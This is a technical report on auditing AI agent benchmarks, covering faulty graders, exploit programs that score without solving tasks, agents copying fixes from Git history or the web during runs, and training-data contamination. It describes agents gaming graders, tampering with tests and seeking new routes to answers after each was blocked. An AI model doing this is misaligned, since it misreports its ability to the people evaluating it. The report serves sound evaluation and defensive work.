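The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of all 500. It was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, because those tests make tasks easy to pass and o3 would be unlikely to keep failing them.

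OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were judged broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither count includes faults that the initial filter missed.

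This audit also found tests with low coverage, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. The top score of 80.3% suggests that agents can pass some broken tasks. It amounts to about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of faults. To reach that score, even an agent that solved every sound task would have to pass at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be genuine, since a strict test can still accept a solution that happens to fit it.

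Wrongful rejections and wrongful passes distort a comparison in different ways. As before, c is the agent's true accuracy, r the rate of wrongful rejections among its correct answers, and f the rate of wrongful passes among its wrong ones. If r and f are the same for the old and new agents,

measured gain = (true gain) × (1 − r − f).

With r at 20% and f at 10%, a true gain of 20 points appears as 14. As long as both agents suffer from the faults equally, the faults shrink a real gain and cannot create a false one. A false gain requires the rates to differ between the two agents. If ability stays the same while r falls from r₁ to r₂ and f rises from f₁ to f₂,

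false gain = c(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − c)(f₂ − f₁).

The table applies this to a change of 30 points in either rate.

| True accuracy c | False gain if r falls from 40% to 10% | False gain if f rises from 0% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 pp | 24 pp |
| 50% | 15 pp | 15 pp |
| 80% | 24 pp | 6 pp |

Fewer wrongful rejections raise an agent's score only when its answers are correct, so this kind of false gain is largest when the agent was already good. Wrongful passes help a weak agent most, because more of its answers are wrong. Fixing wrongful rejections mainly raises the old agent's score, while fixing wrongful passes mainly lowers the new agent's.

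The hidden function name can favour one model, even though the fault seems to affect all models equally. Most agents fail because they cannot guess the name, but a model that saw the original fix during training may remember it. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered nearly impossible.

A grader can pass an answer that is obviously wrong. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a route-planning task in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, where the grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

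### Auditing with agents

Assigning six engineers to each task is expensive, and several groups now use AI agents for a first pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads a benchmark and lists the files that belong to each task. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, reads the instructions, the tests and everything else in the task. For each problem, it records the type (instructions, environment or evaluation), a severity, the supporting file, an explanation and a proposed fix. A "major" problem is one that makes the task unsolvable. In a second mode, the auditor also reads records of earlier agent runs.

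The system examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine domains and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). For agent and tool-use benchmarks, it was 20.6%.

People checked only a small sample of these findings. Of 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, reviewers fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the same rates held everywhere, between 19% and 23% of tasks would have a confirmed major problem. This correction is rough because the sample is small and does not represent all nine domains. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could read earlier runs.

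The auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had corrected 21 problems without seeing the audit. The auditor fully identified 14 of them and partly identified three more. On two scientific benchmarks with published lists of known faults, it fully identified 62.5% and 83.3% of the faults. A fault therefore has a fair chance of going unreported, so a clean report doesn't rule one out.

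Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings. The human checks are better evidence that the flags are right than these higher averages. The averages alone are weak evidence because an auditor that mistook difficult tasks for broken ones would also raise them by removing those tasks.

BenchJack, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looks for the opposite error, a high score without the work. It also uses a coding agent, and it proceeds in three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the evaluator handles anything that the tested agent can influence. It then searches for eight types of flaw:

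- weak separation between the agent and the evaluator
- reference answers within the agent's reach
- an evaluator that executes material supplied by the agent
- a language-model judge that the agent's text can sway
- loose text matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent could have altered
- unnecessary permissions

Finally, it builds a program to get the highest possible score without solving any task, and runs the program through the benchmark's official procedure.

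The program scored close to perfect on nine of ten well-known agent benchmarks, including both SWE-bench sets. BenchJack listed 219 flaws in total. Most affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and the benchmark-wide flaws did the most damage.

A program that runs and receives full marks is strong proof that the score can be obtained without the ability being tested. That proof does not cover each of the 219 flaws individually. Some matter only in combination with others, so the total is a poor measure of how bad a benchmark is. Wang, Li and colleagues also say that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that wrong solutions could pass, but the faults OpenAI reported were mainly tests that reject correct solutions.

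A patched benchmark may still be exploitable. After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original programs scored close to zero almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could pass without solving them had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero within three rounds on WebArena and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Most of the others had basic design flaws that a small patch cannot correct, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same place. So before trusting a repaired evaluation, an auditor should search it again and not just confirm that the old fault is gone.

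### Control submissions

A simpler check is to run the grader on answers whose correct mark is already known. This requires only the grader and some prepared files, not a model.

| Submission | Mark it should get | What the wrong mark reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or unchanged files | Fail | The task passes by default |
| A known wrong answer | Fail | Loose matching or incomplete tests |
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment or test |
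| A right answer in another form the task allows | Pass | An unstated rule about format or method |

Zhu and colleagues ran a control of this kind on the airline tasks of τ-bench, where an empty agent scored 38%. Leaving everything unchanged can be the right outcome, as it was there, so an auditor has to decide for each task what score an empty submission should get.

Known wrong answers work best for checking a grader when they are nearly right, because even a weak test will reject an absurd one. For programming tasks, a good choice is the reference solution with one required feature removed, which would expose low-coverage tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

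Zhang and Long tested two SkillsBench graders with correct answers in different forms. One task asks for the distance of an earthquake from a plate boundary, and the grader allows an error of 0.01 km. Three methods of calculating the distance gave about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km, and only the 3,878 km answer passed. The task prompt does not name a method, but the skill does. Another task asks for formulas in a spreadsheet. Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas in all 143 formula cells, one with the calculated results saved and one without. The workbook with saved results passed all six tests, and the other passed three. The same fault accounted for most of the gain on SpreadsheetBench, a different benchmark.

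Running the grader also prevents false alarms. A third SkillsBench task seemed to have the same spreadsheet fault because its grader opens the file the same way. Zhang and Long dropped the claim when they saw that the grader recalculates the formulas before opening the file.

An auditor can use controls to estimate r and f. If a grader marks n controls without a mistake, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in at least 95% of such tests. For example, if the grader accepts all of 60 right answers, r is below about 5% with the same confidence. This holds only if the controls resemble the answers agents give, so it is best to copy their form from saved outputs.

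For a suspicious gain, the most useful version of this test grades correct answers written in both agents' styles. In a hypothetical example, an auditor writes 100 correct answers in the old agent's usual style and again in the new agent's. The grader credits 55 of the first set and 95 of the second, so r, the share of correct answers it rejects, falls from 45% to 5%. If both agents actually solve 60% of the tasks, the change in style alone would add 0.6 × 40 = 24 percentage points to the score.

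### Connecting a fault with a gain

To attribute a gain to a fault in the benchmark, the auditor has to show that the new agent benefited from the fault more than the old one did. Finding the fault is not enough. BenchJack found a way to get nearly full marks on nine of ten benchmarks, and if a flaw alone discredited a result, no score on those nine would mean anything.

An auditor can compare the gain on faulty tasks with the gain on sound ones. Zhang and Long identified three SkillsBench tasks whose graders relied on rules that appeared in the skills but not in the prompts. Skills raised the scores on these tasks by an average of 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 points over all the runs they analysed. The three tasks make up only 4% of the comparisons, and without them the average gain is still 16.1 points. Part of the 74.6-point gain is also real, because the skills explain how to do the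 work as well as giving the missing rules. Zhang and Long have published corrected prompts that state those rules. Running agents on these prompts would separate the two effects, but they have not yet done so.

Other faults may account for some of the remaining 16.1 points, since Zhang and Long did not examine every large gain in the same depth. They suggest next examining two more tasks, on which skills raised the scores from 0% to 97.4% and from 7.7% to 78.8%.

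This comparison requires enough sound tasks to measure a gain. When a flaw affects every task in a benchmark, as the most damaging ones in BenchJack's audit did, no sound tasks remain, and the evidence has to come from a repaired evaluator or from transcripts of the agent's actions.

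## Transcript reviews and sealed reruns for answers found during the run

Run-time leakage, in which an agent finds the answer during the run, can occur even when the grader is sound and the task text contains no hint of the answer. The score doesn't reveal it because a copied solution passes the same tests as an original one. An auditor needs a transcript review or a sealed rerun to detect it.

### Where the answers are

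Coding benchmarks in the SWE-bench family are especially vulnerable to agents finding answers during the run, because their tasks are real bugs that somebody has already fixed. The agent receives a copy of the project from just before the fix. This copy often includes the project's history in Git, which programmers use to record each change as a "commit". If the benchmark's developers copied the entire history, it contains the later commit that fixed the bug.

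Without that history, an agent with web access can still look for the fix on GitHub, where many of these projects publish their code, or in a newer release. Question-answering benchmarks have a similar problem when somebody posts the questions and answers online. The answer may also be in a file in the agent's environment. CAISI discovered that agents working on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

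When one source of answers is blocked, an agent can look for another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to roughly 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks did not jump. They found that the agent had been reading the fixes in the Git history. After they removed the later commits, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code hosts and public registries of installable software packages. Some of these attempts failed.

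### The SWE-bench history leak

Jacob Kahn reported the exposed commits in 2025 in a public issue in SWE-bench's code repository. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites the issue under the title "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". When Kahn reported the commits, many developers had already tested agents on the affected tasks. Anyone with saved transcripts could check, without repeating the run, whether an agent had used the leak.

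CAISI reviewed SWE-bench Verified logs that it had collected for other purposes. In some of them, Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed commits from after the bug, but CAISI found no case in which the model had viewed the fix. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did find cases on the same benchmark in which models read the human-written fix in the commit history and reproduced it verbatim. So the leak was real, but whether it affected a given agent's score depends on what that agent did.

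SWE-bench's maintainers later removed the future commits from the task environments and did more cleanup in early 2026, according to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor's copies of the environments predated the fix. The same fault recurred in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), and Adams and colleagues found it in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. An auditor therefore has to know which copy of a benchmark produced a score, because the benchmark's name doesn't show whether that copy still contained the future commits.

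### How to review transcripts

A benchmark run can produce hundreds of long transcripts, so reviewers usually start with a text search. For *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that research questions on the web, Pang, Su and colleagues searched the agents' queries and page requests for the names of benchmarks and of sites that host them. This takes little effort but is crude, because an agent can mention such a site innocently or find the answer without using any of the listed terms.

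An audit in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows a strength and a weakness of search terms. The word "Jackpot" appeared in four of the largest model's 500 passing transcripts, and a reviewing model flagged all four. Searching for that word would have raised no false alarms, but it would have missed the other 20 flagged transcripts.

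Next, a language model reads the transcripts. Pang and colleagues had one compare the retrieved text with the original question, and counted a leak only if both the search terms and the model indicated one. Jain's reviewer was an agent that read the task and the full transcript but didn't know whether the run had passed, so it couldn't treat success as a sign of copying. The K2 team gave its reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, the reference solution and the test results as well. A reference solution makes copies easier to recognise, but similarity alone is weak evidence, since a small bug may have only one natural fix. A reviewer that reports a leak should identify the step where the answer entered the transcript.

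People then need to check the verdicts. CAISI used human review to validate every successful case it reported, and revised its review tool to make it more accurate. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says all four of its coding benchmarks were vulnerable to cheating through the Git history or web searches. Poolside removed the history leak from the affected benchmarks, then reviewed the final runs both manually and with a model, and found no significant cheating. The report doesn't say how many runs were flagged, so readers can't tell what "significant" means. The K2 team doesn't mention a human check of its flagged transcripts.

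Missed cases are the hardest errors to find. CAISI warns that its tool may have overlooked some, and Adams and colleagues point out that their reviewing model catches only the kinds of shortcut they already know about. One remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. The K2 audit had 476 unflagged passes. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, reading 60 of them without finding a leak would still allow for up to about 24 missed cases, as many as the reviewer had flagged. Reading 300 without finding one would lower that limit to about five.

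### Why the reported rates differ so much

CAISI's November 2025 review found few cases in which a model succeeded by looking up the answer. On 40 Cybench tasks, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a solution or walkthrough online, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt each, o3 solved two by reading a newer version of the code, which inflated its score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

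Jain's 2026 results are very different. The reviewer examined 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and had taken it from the Git history in 9%.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, tested three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 2 to 4% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

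| Study | Agent and benchmark | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | o3, SWE-bench Verified | Successes that used newer code | 2 of 498 tasks |
| Jain | Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Passes that retrieved the fix | 63% of passes |
| Dan and colleagues | Opus 5, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Any contact with a code host | 32 of 642 attempts |
| Han and colleagues | Perplexity agents, Humanity's Last Exam | A dataset copy among the retrieved pages | About 3.4% of questions |
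| Pang and colleagues | Five models, mainly on BrowseComp | Attempts to reach benchmark material | 2.1 to 11.2% of attempts |
| *K2-Horizon* | K2-Horizon, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Passes that exploited leaked answers or the grader | 24 of 500 passes |

These rates measure different things. Han and colleagues counted a question if a copy of the dataset was among the retrieved pages, whether or not the agent used it. CAISI counted only successes, and says that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. The same number of cases is also usually a higher percentage of passes than of all attempts.

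Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, and suspect that the agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. A low retrieval rate may therefore reflect a limitation of the search tool that a later version could remove.

Prompts can change the rate for the same model. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the agent to work without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that explicit instructions about Git raised the SWE-Bench Pro scores of all four Qwen models tested. Internet access was turned off in these tests, but future commits were still in the environment.

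Like Cursor, Dan and colleagues found a high rate. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, they found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, or 48% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Opus 5's much lower rate in the table shows that a rate from one model and setup may not apply to another, even on closely related tasks.

### How much the score depends on lookup

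Transcript reviews show how often an agent found an answer, but the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. A sealed rerun measures the difference. Let L be the share of tasks on which the agent finds the answer. If its success rate on those tasks is s₁ with the routes open and s₂ with them closed, the score falls by

drop = L × (s₁ − s₂).

This assumes that sealing the environment doesn't affect the other tasks. Agents-A1, one of the models Pang and colleagues tested, tried to reach benchmark material in 11.2% of its attempts. On those questions, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 46.5% when they blocked the routes. The formula gives 0.112 × 45.1 ≈ 5.1 points, the same as the drop they report for the whole benchmark. The other four models dropped by 0.1 to 2.7 points overall. Pang and colleagues compared these models with their own agent, but they give no leakage rate for it.

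Cursor's researchers sealed their rerun by replacing each project's history with a single commit and blocking all network access except to approved package registries. The scores fell by far more than chance would explain, since with 731 tasks the difference between two runs at these scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

| Agent | Benchmark | Open | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
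| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 pp |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 pp |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 pp |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 pp |

Most of the passes that used a retrieved fix did not depend on it. The open score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of them, or about 401. But the sealed rerun produced only about 103 fewer passes. If all of the lost passes came from those 401, Opus 4.8 could solve about three quarters of them without the fix. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that of the 351 solved tasks with copied solutions, 237, or 68%, still passed with GitHub blocked.

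Some of the lost passes may be due to chance, because agents don't solve every task consistently. If a model solves each task 90% of the time, about 35 of 351 earlier passes would fail in a rerun. Rerunning the passes that did not use a lookup, under the same conditions, would show how many failures to expect.

Sealed reruns are most useful for checking a gain when they include both the old and the new agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points when the agents had access to the history and the web, and by 6.0 points when they did not. About 60% of the apparent gain therefore depended on that access. Both models had it in the original runs, but only the newer one benefited much from it.

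Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells Composer. The results are unfavorable to Composer, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro and fell further behind Opus in the sealed rerun. But Jain uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench.

In an independent check, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models before and after closing four routes to leaked information: the Git history, answer files in the environment, code-hosting sites, and revealing task labels. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of the paper, the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fell from 78.8% to 57.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's barely changed, from 50.0% to 49.1%. This cut GLM-5.2's lead from about 29 points to 8. In the original runs, GLM-5.2 had opened local answer files on 103 tasks and found answers online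 on 49, so blocking the internet alone would have left the more common route open.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the questions for which agents had retrieved a copy of the dataset. These were only about 3% of the questions, so the effect on the overall score was at most about half a percentage point. An effect of that size could change the order of two closely matched agents but could not produce a gain of 30 points.

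### Leaks on a few tasks and leaks on all of them

Run-time leakage doesn't have to produce an even gain. The K2 team reviewed eight attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and all 24 flagged passes came from just 10 of the tasks. In 22 of them, the agent had used leaked information:

- eight read the expected answer in a setup file
- five copied a fix from a project's public code, all on the same task
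- five used correct results that were visible in the supplied files
- four downloaded the benchmark's own solution.

In the other two, the agent had manipulated the tests. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. This 3.3-point drop comes entirely from the 10 affected tasks, where the pass rate falls by 30 points. Comparing the gain on affected and unaffected tasks, as with faulty graders, would show this.

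The effect is more even when one route leads to the answers for every task and the agent uses it regularly. This could happen if each task environment contains the project's full history, or if a website lists all the answers. Even then, the gains differ with difficulty. Suppose an agent finds and successfully copies the answer on a share u of its attempts, regardless of the task, and otherwise solves a share c by itself. Its success rate becomes

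c + (1 − c)u.

With u at 60%, success rates of 5, 50 and 95% rise to 62, 80 and 98%. The hardest tasks gain the most, whereas a format fault like the one described earlier affects the easiest tasks most. If an agent suddenly solves the hardest tasks nearly as often as the moderate ones, the transcripts of the hardest tasks are a good place to start reading, although a very large improvement in ability can produce the same pattern.

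Comparing gains across benchmarks can help expose a leak that they don't all share, as in the Poolside case, where the gain appeared on only one. But the Laguna report found all four of its benchmarks vulnerable to some degree, so a model that had learned to search for fixes might improve on all of them.

### What a sealed rerun removes besides the answer

Blocking the internet also blocks documentation, the source code of a project's dependencies, and ordinary research. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered the score much less. If they had compared only the runs with and without search, most of the difference would have looked like leakage, although much of it may have come from legitimate research.

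They also limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those without search. This suggests later pages, which can include copies and discussions of the questions, contributed to the unrestricted scores. A date limit is a useful compromise, but it depends on the search engine having correct dates.

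Agents that rarely look up answers can serve as a control. The scores of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed in the sealed reruns, so the restrictions had not broken the tasks. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised SWE-Bench Pro tasks in an environment that could reach only the model itself. An agent that makes good use of documentation may still lose more points than these did. Comparing the drop on tasks with and without a recorded lookup can help to separate the effect of blocking leaked answers from the effect of blocking documentation. If the score also falls on tasks without a recorded lookup, the restrictions may have removed legitimate help, or the transcript review may have missed some leaks.

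A sealed rerun can also leave some answers available. Cursor's setup still allowed downloads from package registries, and CAISI had seen o3 use one to install a newer version of a project and read the corrected code. The model can also still use answers it memorised in training. When Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents that could not download a fix tampered with the software the tests relied on. The team now applies each agent's changes to a clean copy of the project before grading them.

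### Looking up a fix as normal engineering

Programmers look things up all the time, so one can object that a sealed test penalises good practice. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) takes this view of an agent that had to repair a security fault in bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web content. The bug description hinted that an earlier fault had returned, and the agent searched the project's history for the related issue and read the fix. The paper calls this "a perfectly reasonable strategy" and blames the benchmark for including the answer.

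That is a good argument against calling the agent dishonest, but it doesn't make the score a measure of bug fixing. As CAISI points out, a programmer working on a new bug cannot read how somebody will fix it later. The programmer would have the older history, though, and may need it to understand the code. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* removed only the future commits, so the agent could still use the older history. Cursor deleted the entire history, and some of the drop it measured may come from losing that help.

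In some real situations, the fix already exists. If a company uses an old version of a public program, copying the official fix may be safer than writing a new one. A benchmark for that kind of maintenance should allow lookup and can count better search as a real gain. But that gain would be weak evidence that the agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed before, so a developer who wants to claim both abilities needs both the open and the sealed score.

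Some cases are hard to classify. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write an image-rendering program and found a well-known small renderer on its author's website. The renderer had inspired the task but wasn't its solution, and recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a useful engineering skill. Task instructions can settle some of these cases by stating which sources the agent may use. Adams and colleagues told a model that was especially prone to copying not to use solutions specific to the task, and it used them less often but did not stop.

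## Overlap checks and matched controls for test tasks in the training data

A model with no access to the answers during a test may still reproduce them from memory, without working them out, if the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in its training data. Testing for this is difficult, so it helps to ask first whether training-time leakage could explain the gain at all.

### When exposure can explain a gain

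If the old and new agents use the same model weights and differ only in prompt or scaffold, both had the same exposure to the test tasks in training. By itself, that exposure raises both scores equally. It can affect the gain only if the new prompt or scaffold makes the model use what it memorized more often.

Let m be the share of test tasks whose correct answers the model has memorised, u the share of those on which the agent uses the memorised answer, and c the share of them that it would otherwise solve. If u rises from u₁ to u₂ and nothing else changes,

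false gain = m(1 − c)(u₂ − u₁).

With m at 20%, c at 50%, and u rising from 30% to 80%, the false gain is 5 percentage points. A false gain of 30 points at the same c would require m(u₂ − u₁) to be 60%. The model would therefore need to have memorised at least 60% of the tasks, and even if it had memorised all of them, u would have to rise by 60 points.

If the weights changed, m may have changed too, and the false gain becomes (1 − c)(m₂u₂ − m₁u₁). Training-time leakage is then a possible direct cause of the gain. The new model may have trained on more recent web pages that include the benchmark, or its developers may have fine-tuned it on data that overlaps with the test.

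*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) checked for an interaction of this kind. A language model had to predict how 14 autobiographers would respond to situations described in their books. In some runs, it also received a summary of the person's habits of reasoning, based on one half of the book. A panel of language models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the person had written in the other half. The books are in the public domain and the model may have been trained on them, so the summary might have helped it recall a passage instead of predicting a response.

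Gulaya searched 60 extreme upward jumps in score for shared word sequences and found no matches of six words, two of four words and 12 of three words. Two cases remained candidates for recall from training. Matches of three or four words easily arise by chance. Recall should also help most with famous people, but the summary helped most with the people the model knew least about. However, predictions about famous people may have had less room to improve. The search would miss recall in different words, but recall is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

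### Whether the tasks could have been in the training data

In their audit of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Yang and colleagues checked four conditions for training-time exposure: public tasks, public solutions, a way to match the two, and early enough dates. Under their "fail-closed" rule, which never treats missing evidence as proof that a route is closed, a route is open if the auditors confirm every condition or an actual leak, and partial if they find evidence for only some of the conditions. These are the results for the nine configurations:

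| Route | Open | Partial | Unknown | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt, scaffold or evaluator | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All nine configurations have the same code for training data, partial, but only eight met the first three conditions. The ninth, the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, had neither public solutions nor a way to match them to tasks. The auditors coded all nine as partial because the date condition depends on the model, and they had not established it for any configuration. In an audit of one particular gain, the models are known, and their developers' documents often give a cutoff date for the training data.

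The rule also limits when auditors can make accusations. A repair record showed 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but those visits came from a different scaffold than the one under audit. Yang and colleagues therefore treated it as unknown whether an incident had occurred.

If the training text is available, an auditor can search it for the test tasks. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or word pieces. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics for wireless communication, indexed the 13-grams in its problems and compared them with 12.9 billion 13-grams from the arXiv papers in RedPajama, a public training corpus. Because the index covered the benchmark instead of the corpus, the search needed only about 6 GB of memory. A search of the arXiv papers in a second corpus added no evidence, because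 all 174 problems with matches had exactly the same matches there.

The researchers acknowledge that this method cannot rule out exposure to a paraphrase, the answer alone, another version of the text, or a corpus that nobody outside the company can search. A match also does not prove that the model memorised the task.

A search of the real training data can still put an upper limit on the effect of leakage. Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, had experts check the matches, and found leakage for 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified (cited in Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2026, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*). If the search missed nothing and exposure to one task doesn't help with others, leakage could have added at most 10.6 percentage points to StarCoder's score.

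### Models that write out the test set

Few developers publish their training data, so most tests rely on the model's behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Evaluators usually show a base model several solved examples followed by one test question. The researchers let each model continue writing after its answer and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted a task as leaked only if it was absent from the model's input and the model reproduced the full question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

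| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE often wrote out several test problems in their original order. It also copied the misspelling "examble" from one of them, which is very hard to explain unless that problem was in its training data.

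A low leakage rate is much weaker evidence than a high one. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval but more tests, yet ERNIE's measured leakage on it was only 6.1%, presumably because the strict rule requires an exact match with that benchmark's own reference solutions. False alarms are also possible. All four models had rates of 13 to 14% on WinoGrande, possibly because its questions come in nearly identical pairs and one sentence of a pair suggests the other.

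To measure how much the scores depend on leaked tasks, the researchers calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by counting every leaked task as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

The Anti-Hack score is a worst case, because a model may be able to solve a task that it has also memorised. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K and 17.2% with the leaked questions marked wrong, so it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly (74.0 out of 80.1 percentage points) and about 86% of the others (17.2 out of 19.9). If the other questions were new to the model and equally difficult, memorisation added only about 5 points to its score. But ERNIE may have memorised those questions too without writing them out, in which case its accuracy on them doesn't measure its ability. Only a test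 on new questions could show which explanation is right.

Agents can also reveal knowledge of hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 mentioned rules that appeared only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes this work and partly replicates it on a newer version of the benchmark. In the replication, an automatic judge found possible cases on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. A difference like this between two versions of a model is a good reason to doubt a gain.

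When a task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Standard vocal ranges are common knowledge among musicians, so this is weaker evidence of memorization than a copied misspelling. In a better test, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 still followed that rule. None of these counts measures how many additional tasks the model passed because of what it remembered.

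### Inferring membership from a model's answers

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular task was in a model's training data. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed CGMIA, a membership inference method for programming benchmarks. They fine-tune a second model, the "shadow model", on some of the benchmark's tasks and collect its answers to those tasks and to others it has not seen. They train a classifier to distinguish the two groups of answers by how closely the code resembles the reference solution, whether it passes the tests, and how predictable it was to the model. They then apply the classifier to the answers of the model under investigation.

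CGMIA was tested on four models deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark tasks. Its precision, the share of flagged tasks that were in the training data, averaged 82% to 92% over eight benchmarks, depending on the model. Its recall, the share of leaked tasks that it flagged, was 83% to 89%, and its AUC was 0.89 to 0.95.

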